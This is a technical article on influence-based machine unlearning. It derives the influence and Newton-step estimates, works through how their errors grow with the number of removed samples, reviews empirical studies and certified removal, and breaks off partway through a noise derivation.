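# Error bounds for influence-based machine unlearning as the number of removed samples grows

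## Removing samples from a trained model and measuring the error

Machine unlearning removes the effect of particular training samples from a trained model. The simplest method is to delete the samples and retrain from scratch. Influence-based unlearning avoids retraining by using the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained model to estimate the parameters that retraining would have produced. The estimate is often very good when only a few samples out of many thousands are removed, but it gets worse as that number grows. Theorists did not determine how fast it gets worse until 2026, and then only for one simple kind of model.

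People ask for samples to be removed for different reasons. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, cite legal requirements such as the right to be forgotten. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, mention Flickr users whose photographs were used to train computer-vision models, and also a case unrelated to privacy, in which an attacker has planted poisoned samples in the training data. Retraining without the samples satisfies all of these requests, but it requires a full training run each time. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, call it "prohibitively slow" to retrain for every sample one might want to remove.

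### Training and exact retraining

Take n training samples and a model with d parameters, collected in a vector θ. Each sample has a loss ℓᵢ(θ), which measures how badly the model fits that sample. Regularised empirical risk minimisation picks the parameters that minimise the total loss plus a penalty on large parameters:

F(θ) = ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ) + (nλ/2)‖θ‖²

Linear and logistic regression both have this form. The factor n makes the regularisation strength λ a weight per sample. The minimiser θ̂ is the original model.

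The gradient of F is the vector of its d first derivatives, and it is zero at θ̂. The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The theory leans heavily on strong convexity, a positive lower bound on that curvature. In the definition that Regehr and colleagues use, a loss h is μ-strongly convex if

h(u) ≥ h(w) + ⟨∇h(w), u − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖u − w‖²

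for all parameter vectors w and u. In words, the loss rises above each of its tangent planes at least as fast as a parabola with curvature μ. If every ℓᵢ is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the penalty alone makes F strongly convex with μ = nλ. That gives F a single minimiser. It also keeps the inverse of the Hessian, which the estimates below need, from growing beyond 1/(nλ). Two further conditions turn up in most error bounds: a limit on the size of any one sample's gradient, so that no sample can pull too hard, and a limit on how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move (a "Lipschitz" Hessian).

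The forget set consists of the k samples whose effect must be removed from the model. Exact retraining minimises the same objective without their losses and gives the parameters θ̂₋ₖ. Because many training procedures are random, *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing a model with the same distribution as one trained only on the retained samples. If the loss is strongly convex and training reaches the minimum, that distribution is a single point, θ̂₋ₖ, which every approximate method tries to come close to.

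### Two estimates of the retrained parameters

Both estimates can be computed from three quantities at the original model θ̂. Let g be the sum of the forget set's gradients, H the Hessian of F, and C the part of H that comes from the forget set's losses. Because the gradient of F is zero at θ̂, removing the forget set's losses leaves an objective with gradient −g and Hessian H − C there.

The influence estimate comes from fading the forget set out gradually. Give its samples the weight 1 − t, and let θ(t) be the minimiser at that weight, so that θ(0) is the original model and θ(1) the retrained one. At every t the weighted gradient is zero:

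∇F(θ(t)) − t · (sum of the forget set's gradients at θ(t)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 0 gives H · dθ/dt − g = 0, hence dθ/dt = H⁻¹g. That is the speed at which the parameters start to move when the forget set begins to fade. The influence estimate assumes that they keep this speed until t = 1:

influence estimate = θ̂ + H⁻¹g

Koh and Liang reach the same formula by adding a small extra weight ε to one sample and then setting ε to −1/n. Statisticians have known it since the 1970s as the infinitesimal jackknife. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) derive it for arbitrary sample weights in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, for use in cross-validation rather than unlearning.

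Newton's method takes another route. It approximates a function by the parabola that matches its slope and curvature at the current point, and jumps to the bottom of that parabola. Apply it once to the retained loss, starting at θ̂, where the gradient is −g and the Hessian is H − C:

Newton step = θ̂ + (H − C)⁻¹g

The two formulas differ only in the curvature they divide by. The influence estimate uses the curvature of the full training loss, which includes the removed samples, and the Newton step uses the curvature of the loss on the retained samples alone.

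This small difference has a large effect on the amount of computation required. Inverting a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. The influence estimate can reuse a single inverse, H⁻¹, for any forget set, and the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. The Newton step needs a new inverse for every forget set, and its effects do not add up sample by sample. The influence estimate has therefore stayed in use even though the Newton step is usually more accurate.

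The Newton step has no error when every ℓᵢ is quadratic in θ, as in least-squares regression. The Hessian is then the same everywhere, so the gradient of the retained loss at any θ is exactly −g + (H − C)(θ − θ̂). Setting this to zero and solving for θ gives the Newton step, which therefore gives exactly the retrained model for any k that leaves H − C invertible. Guo and colleagues note that least squares needs no further correction after the update for this reason.

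The same line of algebra gives the error of the influence estimate. For quadratic losses (H − C)(θ̂₋ₖ − θ̂) = g, and multiplying by H⁻¹ yields

H⁻¹g = (I − H⁻¹C)(θ̂₋ₖ − θ̂)

The left side is the change the influence estimate predicts. The right side is the true change, reduced by the matrix H⁻¹C, the forget set's share of the total curvature. If the forget set has a tenth of the curvature in every direction, the estimate is a tenth smaller than the true change.

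The losses used in logistic regression and most other models are not quadratic, so the curvature changes between θ̂ and θ̂₋ₖ, and the Newton step also fails to reach θ̂₋ₖ exactly. Guo and colleagues write the gradient that remains after the step as the difference between the retained loss's Hessians at θ̂ and at a point along the step, multiplied by the step. The remaining gradient is therefore larger when the curvature changes faster or the step is longer. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) splits the influence estimate's error into two parts. The first is the gap between retraining and the Newton step, which involves only third and higher derivatives. The second is the gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate, which comes mainly from leaving C in the Hessian.

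### A worked example: estimating a mean

The estimation of a mean isolates the second gap. The samples are numbers x₁, …, xₙ, the model is a single number θ, and each loss is ½(θ − xᵢ)². With the penalty (nλ/2)θ², the objective has curvature n + nλ. Call this N = n(1 + λ). Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ̂ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/N

which is the ordinary mean when λ = 0 and a mean pulled towards zero otherwise. Now remove k samples and leave the penalty as it is. The curvature drops to N − k, and the retrained value is the sum of the retained numbers divided by N − k.

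The forget set's gradients add up to g = kθ̂ − (sum of the removed numbers). A little algebra shows that the true change is

θ̂₋ₖ − θ̂ = g/(N − k)

which is also the Newton step, as it must be for a quadratic loss. The influence estimate predicts a change of g/N. Dividing the second by the first gives (N − k)/N, or 1 − k/N. The influence estimate always has the right sign here and always falls short, by the fraction k/N, whatever the numbers are.

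With n = 1,000 and no penalty, the shortfall is 1% at k = 10, 10% at k = 100 and 50% at k = 500. With λ = 1, N is 2,000 and the shortfall at k = 500 is 25%.

The size of the error in absolute terms depends on which samples go. Subtracting the predicted change from the true one leaves

error = g · k/(N(N − k))

If the removed samples' gradients all point in the same direction, g grows in proportion to k and the error grows as k², as long as k is small compared with N. If the forget set is drawn at random and the gradients average to zero over the training set, the removed gradients mostly cancel, so g is typically of order √k and the error grows as k^(3/2).

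For example, suppose 500 of the samples equal 1 and the other 500 equal −1, so that θ̂ = 0. The errors in the table are for λ = 0, and "random" is the root-mean-square error over random draws.

| k | Shortfall, λ = 0 | Shortfall, λ = 1 | Error, removing only −1s | Error, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.00010 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 500 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.016 |

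In the last row of the one-sided case, every −1 has been removed, so the retrained mean is 1, but the influence estimate is 0.5. Removing 500 samples at random barely moves the mean, so although the influence estimate captures only half of that movement, its error is small.

Real forget sets usually lie between these extremes. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) shows that, for a given spread of influence scores (the predicted effects of single samples), removing a fixed fraction of the data has the largest predicted effect when the removed samples all have the same score. Removing 1% of the data can produce a predicted shift of at most 0.0995 times that spread, or at most 0.0266 times if the scores follow a normal distribution.

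Computing each single-sample effect exactly and adding these up barely improves the estimate. In the mean example, the exact effect of removing one sample is its gradient divided by N − 1, so the sum over the forget set is g/(N − 1), while the true group effect is g/(N − k). At k = 100 and N = 1,000, the shortfall falls from 10% to 9.9%. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that, for least squares in general, the sum of exact single-sample effects need not be exact for a group. The sum omits the loss of curvature when the samples are removed together. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, propose multiplying such a sum by N/(N − k), which removes nearly all of the error in the unpenalised mean example.

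The example understates how large the error can be, because every sample in it has the same curvature, so k samples out of n carry exactly k/n of the data's curvature. In a regression with one input variable x, a sample's curvature is x², and k samples with large x can carry far more than k/n of the total. These samples are also the most likely to affect the fit, since Broderick and colleagues show that an influential point in such a regression has both a large x and a large residual. In a simulation with 5,000 points, they removed the points with the greatest predicted effect, up to 10% of the data, and refitted the model. The relative error vanished for small removals, and they judged the approximation very good when less than 2.5% of the data was removed.

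### Two conventions for the penalty

The figure of 25% at λ = 1 depends on keeping the penalty at (nλ/2)θ² after half the data is removed. Koh and colleagues set up their problem this way, as do Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*. Removing samples then leaves the penalty's curvature unchanged, and a larger λ shrinks the forget set's share of the total curvature.

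Guo and colleagues instead attach the penalty to the samples. Each sample's loss includes (λ/2)‖θ‖², so the total penalty falls to ((n − k)λ/2)‖θ‖² after k samples are removed. Koh and Liang likewise include any regularisation in the sample losses. In the mean example, the forget set's curvature is now k(1 + λ) out of n(1 + λ), and its gradient sum g gains the term kλθ̂. The true change is g/((n − k)(1 + λ)) and the influence estimate is g/(n(1 + λ)), so the ratio of the estimate to the true change is 1 − k/n. Because the factor 1 + λ cancels, removing half the samples now gives a shortfall of 50% for any λ.

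The choice also affects random removal. At θ̂ it is the gradient of the whole objective that is zero, penalty included. If the penalty belongs to the samples, their gradients average to zero and a random forget set gives growth of k^(3/2) at any λ. If the penalty stands apart, the gradients in the mean example average to −λθ̂. A random forget set then has a systematic pull of −kλθ̂, which brings back a term in k² unless λ = 0 or the data have mean zero. (The data in the table have mean zero, so they escape this.)

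Both conventions are valid, but they define different retrained models, so an error bound for one does not automatically hold for the other. From here on, λ is the weight per sample, so the penalty for the full training set is (nλ/2)‖θ‖², and it keeps that size after a removal unless the text says it shrinks. Koh and colleagues and Zou and colleagues use λ for the weight of the whole penalty, so their values need to be divided by n. After this division, the values that Koh and colleagues chose by cross-validation range from 0.0001 to 0.022. In the mean example, even 0.022 would only reduce the shortfall at k = 500 from 50% to about 49%. The penalty can have a larger effect in other models, because the data may supply very little curvature in some directions and the penalty then supplies most of it.

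### Three ways to state the error

"The error" of an unlearning method can mean three different things, and papers that seem to disagree are sometimes reporting different ones.

Absolute error, or approximation error, is the distance in parameter space between the estimate and θ̂₋ₖ. Most theorems bound this quantity, and it also determines how much noise a certified guarantee needs. On its own, it can make a method look more accurate than it is. In the table, removing 100 random samples gives an error of about 0.001, but the true change is only about 0.01, so the error is about 10% of the change.

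Relative error is the absolute error divided by the removal effect, which is the distance between the original and the retrained parameters. Releasing the original model unchanged gives a relative error of 100%, so an estimate is worth computing only if its relative error is lower. In the mean example, the relative error at k = 100 is 10% for both the one-sided and the random forget set, although their absolute errors differ by a factor of more than ten. Stronger regularisation can lower the absolute error simply because it makes the model respond less to any removal. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 cuts the absolute error for the one-sided set at k = 500 from 0.5 to 0.083, a factor of six, but the removal effect also drops from 1 to 0.33, so the relative error only halves.

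Prediction error compares the predictions or losses of the estimated and retrained models on the same data. Koh and colleagues track the change in the prediction for a test sample, in the loss on a test sample, and in the loss on the removed samples. Zou and colleagues use the expected difference between the two models' losses on a fresh sample. In the mean example, the parameter is the prediction, so parameter error and prediction error are the same, but they can differ when a model has many parameters. A linear model predicts from the product x·θ, so an error vector e in the parameters changes the prediction by x·e. If e points in a random direction among d dimensions, this change is typically smaller than ‖x‖‖e‖ by a factor of about √d, so a sizeable parameter error can barely change most predictions. Rubinstein and Hopkins account for this by plotting the parameter error weighted by the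 training inputs, which equals the square root of the sum of squared prediction errors on those inputs.

The shortfall matrix H⁻¹C may shrink the predicted change much more in some directions than in others, which changes its direction as well as its length. The influence estimate and the Newton step can then disagree about whether a single test prediction goes up or down. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic data on which this happens.

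## The first error bounds and the first tests on large groups, up to 2019

Statisticians developed both estimates decades before work on machine unlearning began. They wanted to know how much a fitted model depends on one sample or a few, so the early theory suits small k. In 2019, Koh and colleagues still knew of no experiment that tested the influence estimate by removing a fixed fraction of the data.

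### Tools built for one sample at a time

The influence estimate goes back to a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum in which Jaeckel introduced the infinitesimal jackknife. The ordinary jackknife refits a model once for each sample, leaving that sample out, and uses the spread of the refits to judge how uncertain the fit is. Jaeckel replaced the refits with derivatives. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) used essentially the same derivative to study how an estimator responds to slight changes in the data distribution, which he called local robustness. The derivative may not accurately describe the response to a large change.

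The Newton step came into use through logistic regression, where leaving out a sample means rerunning an iterative solver. In 1981 Pregibon proposed running a single iteration from the full fit instead. Williams (1987), in *Generalized Linear Model Diagnostics Using the Deviance and Single Case Deletions*, used this one-step approximation to derive residuals for spotting outliers. Pregibon's illustration used only 39 samples, according to SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*. In a data set that small, one sample is 2.6% of the data, and the approximation can fail even at k = 1. In lecture notes on regression, Breheny warns that the approximation is usually good but may be far off when one point has a very large influence.

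Koh and colleagues cite two early remarks that hint at how influence estimates behave when more samples are removed, but neither came with an error bound. Pregibon remarked that influence tends to be conservative, and Hampel and coauthors commented in 1986 that "bold extrapolations" are often still useful.

### The classical bound for the Newton step

By 2019 several groups had proved error bounds for the Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe the proofs as variations on one argument, which Koh and colleagues adapted from the textbook analysis of Newton's method. The gradient left after the step is of second order in the step's length, and under strong convexity a small gradient means that the parameters are close to the exact minimizer.

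Write A(θ) for the Hessian of the retained loss at θ. At the original model this is A = H − C, and the Newton step moves the parameters by Δ = A⁻¹g. The bound needs three constants:

- G is the length of the largest single-sample gradient at θ̂.
- M is the Lipschitz constant of the retained Hessian: A(θ) and A(θ′) differ by at most M‖θ − θ′‖.
- μ is the strong convexity constant of the retained loss, so the inverse of A(θ) is never larger than 1/μ.

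The forget set contributes k gradients, none longer than G, so

‖g‖ ≤ kG  (1)

Multiplying a vector by A⁻¹ stretches it by at most 1/μ, which limits the length of the step:

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖g‖/μ ≤ kG/μ  (2)

Now follow the gradient of the retained loss along the step. It starts at −g and changes at the rate A(θ̂ + tΔ)Δ as t runs from 0 to 1. If the Hessian kept its starting value A, the total change would be AΔ = g and the gradient would end at exactly zero. Whatever gradient r remains at the end therefore comes from the change in the Hessian:

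r = ∫₀¹ [A(θ̂ + tΔ) − A] Δ dt

The matrix in brackets has size at most M·t‖Δ‖, and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so

‖r‖ ≤ (M/2)‖Δ‖²  (3)

The gradient is zero at the retrained model θ̂₋ₖ, and strong convexity makes it grow by at least μ per unit of distance from there. A point where the gradient is r must then lie within ‖r‖/μ of θ̂₋ₖ:

‖Newton step − θ̂₋ₖ‖ ≤ ‖r‖/μ  (4)

Putting (2) into (3) and (3) into (4) gives the classical bound:

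‖Newton step − θ̂₋ₖ‖ ≤ M k² G² / (2μ³)

The factor k² appears because the remaining gradient depends on the square of the step's length, which can be proportional to k. Two of the three factors of 1/μ come from the same square. The third comes from converting a gradient back into a distance in (4).

M and μ are constants for sums over the samples, so both usually grow in proportion to n. If M = nm and μ = nc, the bound becomes (k/n)² · mG²/(2c³). For a given kind of data, the bound therefore depends on k and n only through the fraction removed, k/n.

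Koh and colleagues state the result with a constant twice as large. For μ they take the penalty's curvature, nλ, plus the smallest eigenvalue of the data's Hessian at the original model. This value can be slightly too large, because removing samples or moving the parameters can lower that eigenvalue. Convexity alone guarantees only nλ.

Every inequality in the chain can lose something:

- Step (1) is exact only if all k gradients have the maximum length and point the same way. If they point in random directions, ‖g‖ is closer to √k·G, and k² becomes k in the final bound.
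- Steps (2) and (4) treat g and r as if they lay along the flattest direction of the loss, where dividing by the curvature stretches a vector most.
- Step (3) assumes that the Hessian changes as fast as it can all the way along the step.
- The constant μ must hold at every θ. In logistic regression the data's curvature fades towards zero as the parameters grow, so only nλ is left, and with a small λ the bound becomes nearly useless.

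### A one-parameter check

These losses can be measured in a logistic regression with a single parameter θ and no inputs, which gives every sample the same probability, 1/(1 + e^−θ), of having label 1. With 800 samples labeled 1, 200 labeled 0 and no penalty, the fitted parameter is θ̂ = ln(800/200) ≈ 1.386. Removing k samples with label 0 changes it to ln(800/(200 − k)), so the true change is −ln(1 − k/200). The influence estimate predicts a change of k/200, and the Newton step predicts 5k/(1,000 − k).

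In the table, the bound uses the lowest curvature between the original and the retrained model as μ.

| k | True change | Error of influence estimate | Error of Newton step | Classical bound for Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0513 | 0.0013 | 0.00079 | 0.00084 |
| 20 | 0.1054 | 0.0054 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.39 |

Doubling k from 10 to 20 multiplies both errors by about four, as expected from the k² scaling. At k = 10 the bound is only 7% too large, because the removed gradients are all equal and there is only one direction to move in, so steps (1), (2) and (4) lose almost nothing. The form of the bound is therefore sound, but its constants can make it far too large. With a penalty of λ = 0.001 and no other knowledge of the curvature, μ would have to be 1 instead of about 154. The bound at k = 10 would then be about 3,000, while the actual error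 is less than 0.001.

The Newton step is only slightly better than the influence estimate on these data. At k = 100, it falls 20% short of the true change, and the influence estimate falls 28% short. If the data instead start with 500 samples of each label and 100 samples with label 0 are removed, the influence estimate falls 10% short and the Newton step 0.4%. The third derivative of the logistic loss is zero where the predicted probability is one half, so the curvature barely changes along the step and the Newton step is almost exact.

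A similar calculation covers the influence estimate. Its gap from the Newton step is H⁻¹CΔ. If no single sample has curvature above B, then C is at most kB, and the gap is at most k²BG/μ². The total error of the influence estimate is thus at most

k² · [BG/μ² + MG²/(2μ³)]

The first term comes from the curvature lost when the forget set is removed, and the second from the change in curvature as the parameters move. Both terms grow as k², so the classical argument gives the two methods the same dependence on k and cannot explain why one would be much more accurate than the other. Rubinstein and Hopkins gave an explanation in 2026.

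### A guarantee for all forget sets of a given size

Giordano and colleagues bounded the error of the influence estimate directly. Leaving out k samples means setting k sample weights to zero, and their theorem covers every such choice at once. Earlier proofs in statistics required the largest single-sample gradient to stay bounded as the number of samples grows. This fails even when estimating the mean of normally distributed data, because the most extreme sample keeps getting more extreme. Giordano and colleagues require only that the mean squares of the gradients and Hessians stay bounded. They also assume that the average Hessian of the full training loss has an inverse no larger than a constant, here called K, throughout a bounded parameter region, and that the Hessians are Lipschitz near θ̂.

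The remaining condition concerns the forget sets. Let δ be the most that leaving out any k samples can shift the average gradient or the average Hessian, anywhere in the parameter region. If the gradients and Hessians are bounded, δ is of order k/n. Giordano and colleagues first show that the removal effect is at most Kδ. If δ is small enough, the error of the influence estimate is at most

2K²(1 + dWLK) · δ²

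where L is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessians and W bounds the root mean square of the weights. Multiplying out gives one term with K² and another with LK³, the same two powers of inverse curvature as in the calculation above.

Their proof shows where the second factor of δ comes from. The true change is Ā⁻¹g, where Ā is the retained Hessian averaged along the line from the original to the retrained model. The influence estimate uses H⁻¹g. The difference between the two is

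Ā⁻¹ (H − Ā) H⁻¹g

The last part, H⁻¹g, is the predicted change, of order δ. The middle part is the difference between two Hessians, relative to n, and is also of order δ. The error is thus a small change in curvature multiplied by a small change in parameters, and is of order (k/n)². The removal effect contains only one such factor and can be of order k/n. Since δ is a maximum over all forget sets of size k, the bound holds even for a set that someone picks after looking at the data.

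The ratio of these two orders, k/n, is a fair guide to the relative error only when removal has the largest possible effect on the model. Removing a random set typically moves the model by only about √k/n, but the error bound is still (k/n)². Ignoring constants, the bound is larger than the typical effect once k exceeds n^(2/3), or 100 samples when n is 1,000. Beyond that, the bound no longer guarantees that the estimate is better than leaving the model unchanged.

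If gradients are unbounded, the largest gradient can grow like √n and still satisfy the condition on the mean square, so the error bound for a fixed k falls only as 1/n instead of 1/n². With bounded gradients, Giordano and colleagues match the 1/n² rate that Beirami and coauthors claimed in 2017 for leaving out one sample, although Beirami's method computes a new inverse Hessian for every removal.

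Requiring δ to be small ensures that the retained loss keeps at least half the curvature that K guarantees for the full loss. In the earlier mean example, with 500 samples at 1, 500 at −1, and parameters confined to the interval from −1 to 1, δ equals 2k/n and the theorem applies only up to k = 250. At k = 100 the bound is 0.08, while the actual error is 0.011 when all the removed samples are −1s. The gap is likely to be wider in models with many parameters, because the dimension d appears explicitly in the bound and δ sums the absolute values of all the entries of the gradient and the d × d Hessian.

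Giordano and colleagues tested the estimate mainly on cross-validation with few samples left out. On simulated logistic and Poisson regressions with 100 input variables, it ran about ten times faster than exact leave-one-out cross-validation and consistently but slightly underestimated the error that the exact method gave. In a genomics application, its performance depended heavily on the quality of the original fit. Some optimisers stopped at points where the gradient was still fairly large, and the estimate worked poorly there, as expected, because the derivation assumes a gradient of zero at θ̂.

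These results give an error bound that shrinks as n grows if k is fixed, but not if k is a fixed fraction of n.

### Removing up to a quarter of the data

Koh and colleagues tested that case on logistic regression with an L2 penalty, using the softmax version when there were more than two classes.

| Data set | Task | n | d | λ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 0.00022 | 68.2% |
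| Enron | Spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.001 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish in an image | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 0.001 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Whether a text links a chemical to a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 0.0001 | 67.4% |
| MultiNLI | Whether two sentences agree | 392,702 | 600 | 0.0001 | 50.4% |

Enron has almost as many features as samples. Dogfish has more features than samples, so its data leave some directions without curvature, and the curvature in those directions has to come from the penalty.

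For each data set except MultiNLI, where repeated retraining would have required too much computation, Koh and colleagues built about 1,700 forget sets containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the influence estimate as inaccurate as possible, they looked for samples that would pull the model in the same direction. Some sets held samples with similar values of one feature, and others came from clustering the samples by their features or gradients. As milder cases, they also drew samples at random from one class and from the whole data set. Most sets, 1,200 per data set, contained samples with strongly positive or strongly negative influence on the loss at one of six test points, three chosen at random and three with the highest loss.

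They then retrained the model without each set and compared the predicted with the actual changes in test prediction, test loss and loss on the removed samples. The predicted and actual changes ranked the sets in nearly the same order, with a Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orders) between 0.89 and 0.99 in all comparisons. However, absolute and relative errors were often large, and the predicted change was usually smaller than the actual one. The exception was the test loss for sets whose removal lowers it, because the test loss curves upwards and this curvature adds a positive amount to the actual change whichever way the model moves.

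A high rank correlation is limited evidence for unlearning, which depends on how far each prediction is from the true change. The correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were half the true change. The comparison also pooled sets whose sizes differed by a factor of up to 100. Large sets tend to have large predicted and actual effects, so set size may explain some of the agreement.

Koh and colleagues also tested groups that occur naturally in the data. In the CDR data, 28 simple rules had labelled the samples, and the samples labelled by one rule formed a group. The predicted and actual changes in total test loss from removing these groups had a rank correlation of 1. In MultiNLI, 380 crowdworkers had written the examples, and each worker's examples formed a group. Here the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. The most prolific worker had written 35,000 examples, about 9% of the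 data, and retraining without those examples changed overall test performance in the direction the influence estimate had predicted.

The Newton step estimated the size of the effect much more accurately than the influence estimate did. Koh and colleagues computed it for the constructed groups on four data sets, leaving out MNIST because it required too much computation. They describe the remaining error as "strikingly small" in most settings, though it was somewhat larger on Diabetes. Most of the influence estimate's error on these data therefore came from using the curvature of the full training loss.

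### Why the estimate fell short, and why theory expected worse

The shortfall matrix H⁻¹C explains the systematic underestimation. In a direction where the forget set's share of the curvature is s, the Newton change is 1/(1 − s) times the influence change, and this factor is at least 1 because s is never negative. Koh and colleagues use this to derive guarantees for two special cases.

For the loss on the removed samples, they prove that the influence estimate cannot exceed the Newton estimate, apart from a term that depends on third derivatives. The same gradients g determine both how the model moves and how that loss responds, so stretching the move can only increase the predicted effect. They also prove underestimation for a test prediction when the forget set consists of k copies of one sample. The Newton change in the prediction is then the influence change divided by

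1 − k · φ″ · xᵀH⁻¹x

where x is the sample's input vector and φ″ is the second derivative of its loss with respect to the model's linear output. The quantity subtracted from 1 is the copies' share of the curvature along their own direction. If few other samples point that way, the share is close to 1 and the influence estimate misses most of the effect.

No such guarantee exists for a general group and a general test point, and Koh and colleagues built two counterexamples. The first has 120 training points in 60 dimensions and almost no penalty. They searched for the pairs of points on which the two estimates differ most in direction, then solved for a test point at which the predictions no longer correlate. Each forget set had two members, so a small k does not ensure accuracy when d is half of n and someone selects the worst cases. In the second example, repeated samples lie along two perpendicular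 axes. The influence estimate is always too small there, but by very different factors on the two axes, so a group with a small predicted effect can have a large actual one.

Even in the special cases, the guarantees are far too weak to explain why the measured effects followed a tight curve. For copies of one sample, they place the Newton change between 1 and 1 + σ/(nλ) times the influence change, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's Hessian. If σ/n is 1 and λ is 0.001, the upper limit is 1,001 times the influence prediction, and the corresponding limit for the loss on the removed samples is about 500,000 times the prediction.

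The upper limit applies when the forget set holds all of the data's curvature in the sharpest direction, leaving only the penalty after removal. A quarter of an ordinary data set is unlikely to do that. If a group's share of the curvature equaled its share of the samples, the factor would be 1.33 for the largest groups in the experiment and close to 1 for the smallest, and the ranking would stay mostly the same. Koh and colleagues did not establish that real data behave this way. They left open why the correlation was so strong and suggested that some property of real data distributions must be responsible.

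### A second-order correction

If lost curvature causes most of the error, one can try to correct for it without inverting a new matrix. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, did this by adding the second-order term to the expansion in the sample weights. They included it because it is of order (k/n)² for a group of k samples, although it is negligible for a single sample, at order 1/n².

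They work with the average loss and increase the weights of the retained samples as those of the forget set fall, so that the weights always add up to the same total. Write q = k/n for the fraction removed and u = H⁻¹g for the change that the influence estimate predicts. Their estimate of the change is

[(1 − 2q)u + H⁻¹C u] / (1 − q)²

If the forget set's share of the curvature equals q in every direction, the formula reduces to u/(1 − q), which is exact for the mean example without a penalty. If a tenth of the samples account for 30% of the curvature in a quadratic model, the plain influence estimate falls 30% short and the corrected estimate falls 5% short.

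The correction requires one extra multiplication by the Hessian, which takes far less computation than a new inverse. The corrected estimate is no longer additive, because H⁻¹C u contains a term for every pair of removed samples. Ranking samples individually therefore no longer finds the group with the largest predicted effect.

Basu and colleagues tested the formula on logistic regression with MNIST and with 10,000 synthetic points, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the data. They computed the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects on a misclassified test point. For random groups on MNIST, the correction raised the correlation by more than 55% when half of the data was removed, and almost always by more than 40% when more than 36% was removed. It made little difference for small random groups. For groups drawn from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15%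 at every size.

These correlations compare groups of the same size, and multiplying all predictions by the same factor 1/(1 − q) leaves such a correlation unchanged, so the gain must come from the curvature term. The plain influence estimate left so much room for improvement at a fixed size that the pooled correlations of Koh and colleagues also seem to be partly due to mixing group sizes. On a small neural network, both versions underestimated the effects and neither correlated significantly with them.

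The correction is incomplete for any loss that is not quadratic. Basu and colleagues assume that the third derivatives of the loss are small and drop the term that contains them. That term is also of order (k/n)², so the error still grows as k², with a smaller constant at best. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) bounds the full second-order term, including the part that Basu and colleagues drop. The curvature lost by removing samples is multiplied by the inverse curvature squared, and the third derivatives by the inverse curvature cubed, so the dropped part can dominate when the loss is flat. In the one-parameter logistic regression with 800 and 200 samples, all samples have the same curvature and the formula of Basu and colleagues coincides with the Newton step. At k = 10 its error is 0.00079. Keeping the third derivative reduces the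 error to 0.00004.

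## From error bounds to certified removal, 2020 to 2023

Before 2020, researchers used error bounds mainly to judge how far they could trust an estimate. They then began also using the bounds to decide how much random noise to add to a model to hide the estimate's error. Noise makes the model less accurate, and if the bound is ten times too large, they add ten times more noise than they need.

### A close estimate can still give a sample away

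Guo and colleagues use a linear regression with d input variables and d training samples to show that a model can be close to the retrained one and still reveal a removed sample. Sample i has a 1 for variable i, a 0 for every other variable, and the target value i, so only sample i affects coefficient i. If training penalises large coefficients, coefficient i is non-zero when sample i is in the data and exactly zero when it is not. If an approximate removal shrinks the coefficient from 3 to 0.001, the error is tiny, but the non-zero value still reveals that sample i was in the training data.

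Certified removal rules this out by comparing probabilities instead of distances. For every set W of possible models and every permitted forget set, it requires

P(unlearned model in W) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in W) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models have the same distribution. A positive ε lets the probabilities differ by a factor of up to e^ε, and δ is a small extra allowance for rare outcomes. Imagine an inspector with a test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models as containing the removed data. With ε = 1, the same test can flag at most 13.6% of the unlearned models, plus δ.

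A deterministic estimate can meet this condition only if it is exact. Retraining without noise always gives the same point, θ̂₋ₖ. If W contains only that point, the retrained model is in W with probability 1, and an inexact estimate is in W with probability 0. The inequality then fails for every ε unless δ is 1. Both models therefore need noise, and the certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has noise of the same kind.

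The two inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard for training on sensitive data, which applies them to models trained on any two data sets that differ in one sample. A model trained this way needs no update when someone asks for a removal, because it hardly depended on that sample. But a model can allow complete removal without being differentially private. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not private because it keeps its training samples, yet deleting a stored sample removes it completely.

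### Noise in proportion to the error

Let r now be a proven upper limit on the approximation error, the distance between the estimate θ̃ and the retrained model. (In the previous section, r was the leftover gradient.) If we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d parameters of both models, the released models follow two normal distributions with the same spread and with centres at most r apart.

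The certificate depends on how much more likely a released model w is under one cloud than under the other. The logarithm of that ratio is

(‖w − θ̂₋ₖ‖² − ‖w − θ̃‖²) / (2σ²)

If w came from the estimate's cloud and the centres are exactly r apart, expanding the squares gives

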